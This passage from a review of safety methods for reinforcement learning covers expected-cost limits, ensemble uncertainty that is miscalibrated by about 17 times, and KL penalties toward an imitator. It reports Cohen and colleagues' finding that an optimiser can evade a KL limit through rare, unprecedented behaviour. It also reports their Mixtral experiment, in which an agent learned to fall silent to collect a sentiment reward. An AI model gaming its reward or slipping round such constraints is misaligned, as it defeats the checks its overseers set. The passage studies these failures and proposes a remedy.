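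A limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters. A policy with a 1% chance of a collision costing 1,500 meets a limit of 15. Both methods also return the agent to a starting position after each episode, and both papers leave learning without resets to future work. An agent that expands outwards from policies it knows to be safe may never reach a better one. Vignola and colleagues guarantee near-optimal reward only among policies the agent can reach by small changes without passing through an unsafe policy.

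### Confidence where there are no data

The guarantees for confidence sets assume that the uncertainty estimates are right. An approximate posterior can assign low uncertainty where it has no data, and an agent that searches for the best plan tends to choose plans that lead there. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have random errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent will pick the plan whose value is most overestimated, which will appear to be worth about 0.82.

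*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect. Its planner improves an existing policy by searching in a learned model, and cuts a simulation short when two networks in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold. Without this cut-off, the planner did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve. But the cut-off removes only errors that the networks disagree about, so an agent that optimises hard enough will then look for errors that they share.

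Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of five models matches their errors in predicting a four-legged robot's movements. In forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was much too small. Only 4.6% of errors were within one stated standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if the uncertainty were right and the errors were normally distributed. For normal errors, this would mean that the stated uncertainty was about 17 times too small.

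The way the software made long forecasts caused part of the problem. After each step, all five networks restarted from their average prediction, so their forecasts couldn't drift apart as the errors built up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The networks also have most of their internal structure in common, so their predictions can differ only in how each network uses the output of that common part. Even one step ahead, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied.

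For MOPO's penalty, the ranking may be enough, since a designer can multiply a number that is too small by a larger $\lambda$. But the factor needed changes with the length of the forecast, so no single $\lambda$ is right for every length. A confidence set depends directly on the scale, because a set that is 17 times too narrow will usually leave out the true environment. Singh adjusted the scale separately for each forecast length. This corrected the share of errors within one standard deviation but not the share within two, and the largest errors matter most for safety.

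Singh used one robot, one gait and one set of recordings, and trained no policy, so the test doesn't show how much harm the errors would do. But the recordings showed ordinary walking, and an optimiser could steer the robot into much stranger states, where the estimates may well be worse.

Good calibration on average is not enough either, because a model can still be badly calibrated in rare dangerous cases, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns. For example, if 1% of states are dangerous, a model's 95% intervals can be wrong in all of them and still be right 95% of the time overall, as long as they are right in 96% of the safe states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore treats choosing the threshold at which disagreement counts as dangerous as a separate problem.

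### Staying close to an imitator

Another way to keep an optimiser out of unfamiliar situations is to make it behave much like someone people trust. Developers train language models this way, rewarding a model for good answers but penalising it for moving too far from an earlier model that only imitates human writing. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, or relative entropy, between the agent's policy and the imitator's. It is large if the agent often takes actions that the imitator would be very unlikely to take.

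In the paper on simple unprecedented events, Cohen and colleagues show that this gives little protection when the imitator is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over candidate models of the trusted person. The technician in the earlier example would never open three valves in a dangerous order. An imitator trained on a limited number of start-ups can't rule that order out, and might give it a probability of 1%. An agent that always opens the valves in that order would then have a KL divergence of only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the technician.

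The theorem uses look-alikes of the person rather than of the environment. For each model of the trusted person, the class also contains a copy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event $E$ and then earns as much reward as possible by any means. If the extra code for the copy takes $k$ bits, the copy keeps at least $2^{-k}$ of the original's weight until $E$ happens, just as a look-alike environment does. After $E$, the agent can follow the reward-maximising policy while using at most $k \ln 2$ of its allowance in total, which is about 35 for 50 bits. Even an allowance as small as 0.001 per action adds up to 100 over 100,000 actions, nearly three times what the agent needs.

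More recordings of the person don't remove these copies, since the recordings contain no case of $E$. A pessimistic agent stays careful because it must take seriously the possibility that a new event leads to ruin. By the same reasoning, an imitator must take seriously the possibility that a trusted person would suddenly behave very differently, and this helps an optimiser get around its limit.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and a separate program rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the imitator. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator over a whole conversation could be at most 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

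The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also fell silent, the scoring program rated the empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its divergence allowance early on to establish the silence. After that, the imitator assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost nothing to the divergence. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent in this way even that often. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original Mixtral above the agent 85% of the time with an allowance of 10 and 89% with 20. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the allowance, the agent was silent at least as often.

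This was a mild failure in a system that isn't explicitly Bayesian. It supports the claim that an agent can easily switch an imitator to a simple, unusual pattern, but doesn't test whether the best-rewarded policies are simple because they maximise reward.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It takes a set of credible models of the person, selected the same way the guardrail selects its theories, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. Suppose three models assign the dangerous valve order probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.05, and the usual order 1, 0.99 and 0.95. The imitator assigns 0 to the dangerous order and 0.95 to the usual one, and the remaining 0.05 is the probability that it asks for help. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays close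 to the imitator must then stay at least as close to the person.

Nobody has tested this remedy, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might stand in for the credible set. But they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover every important possibility in the posterior.
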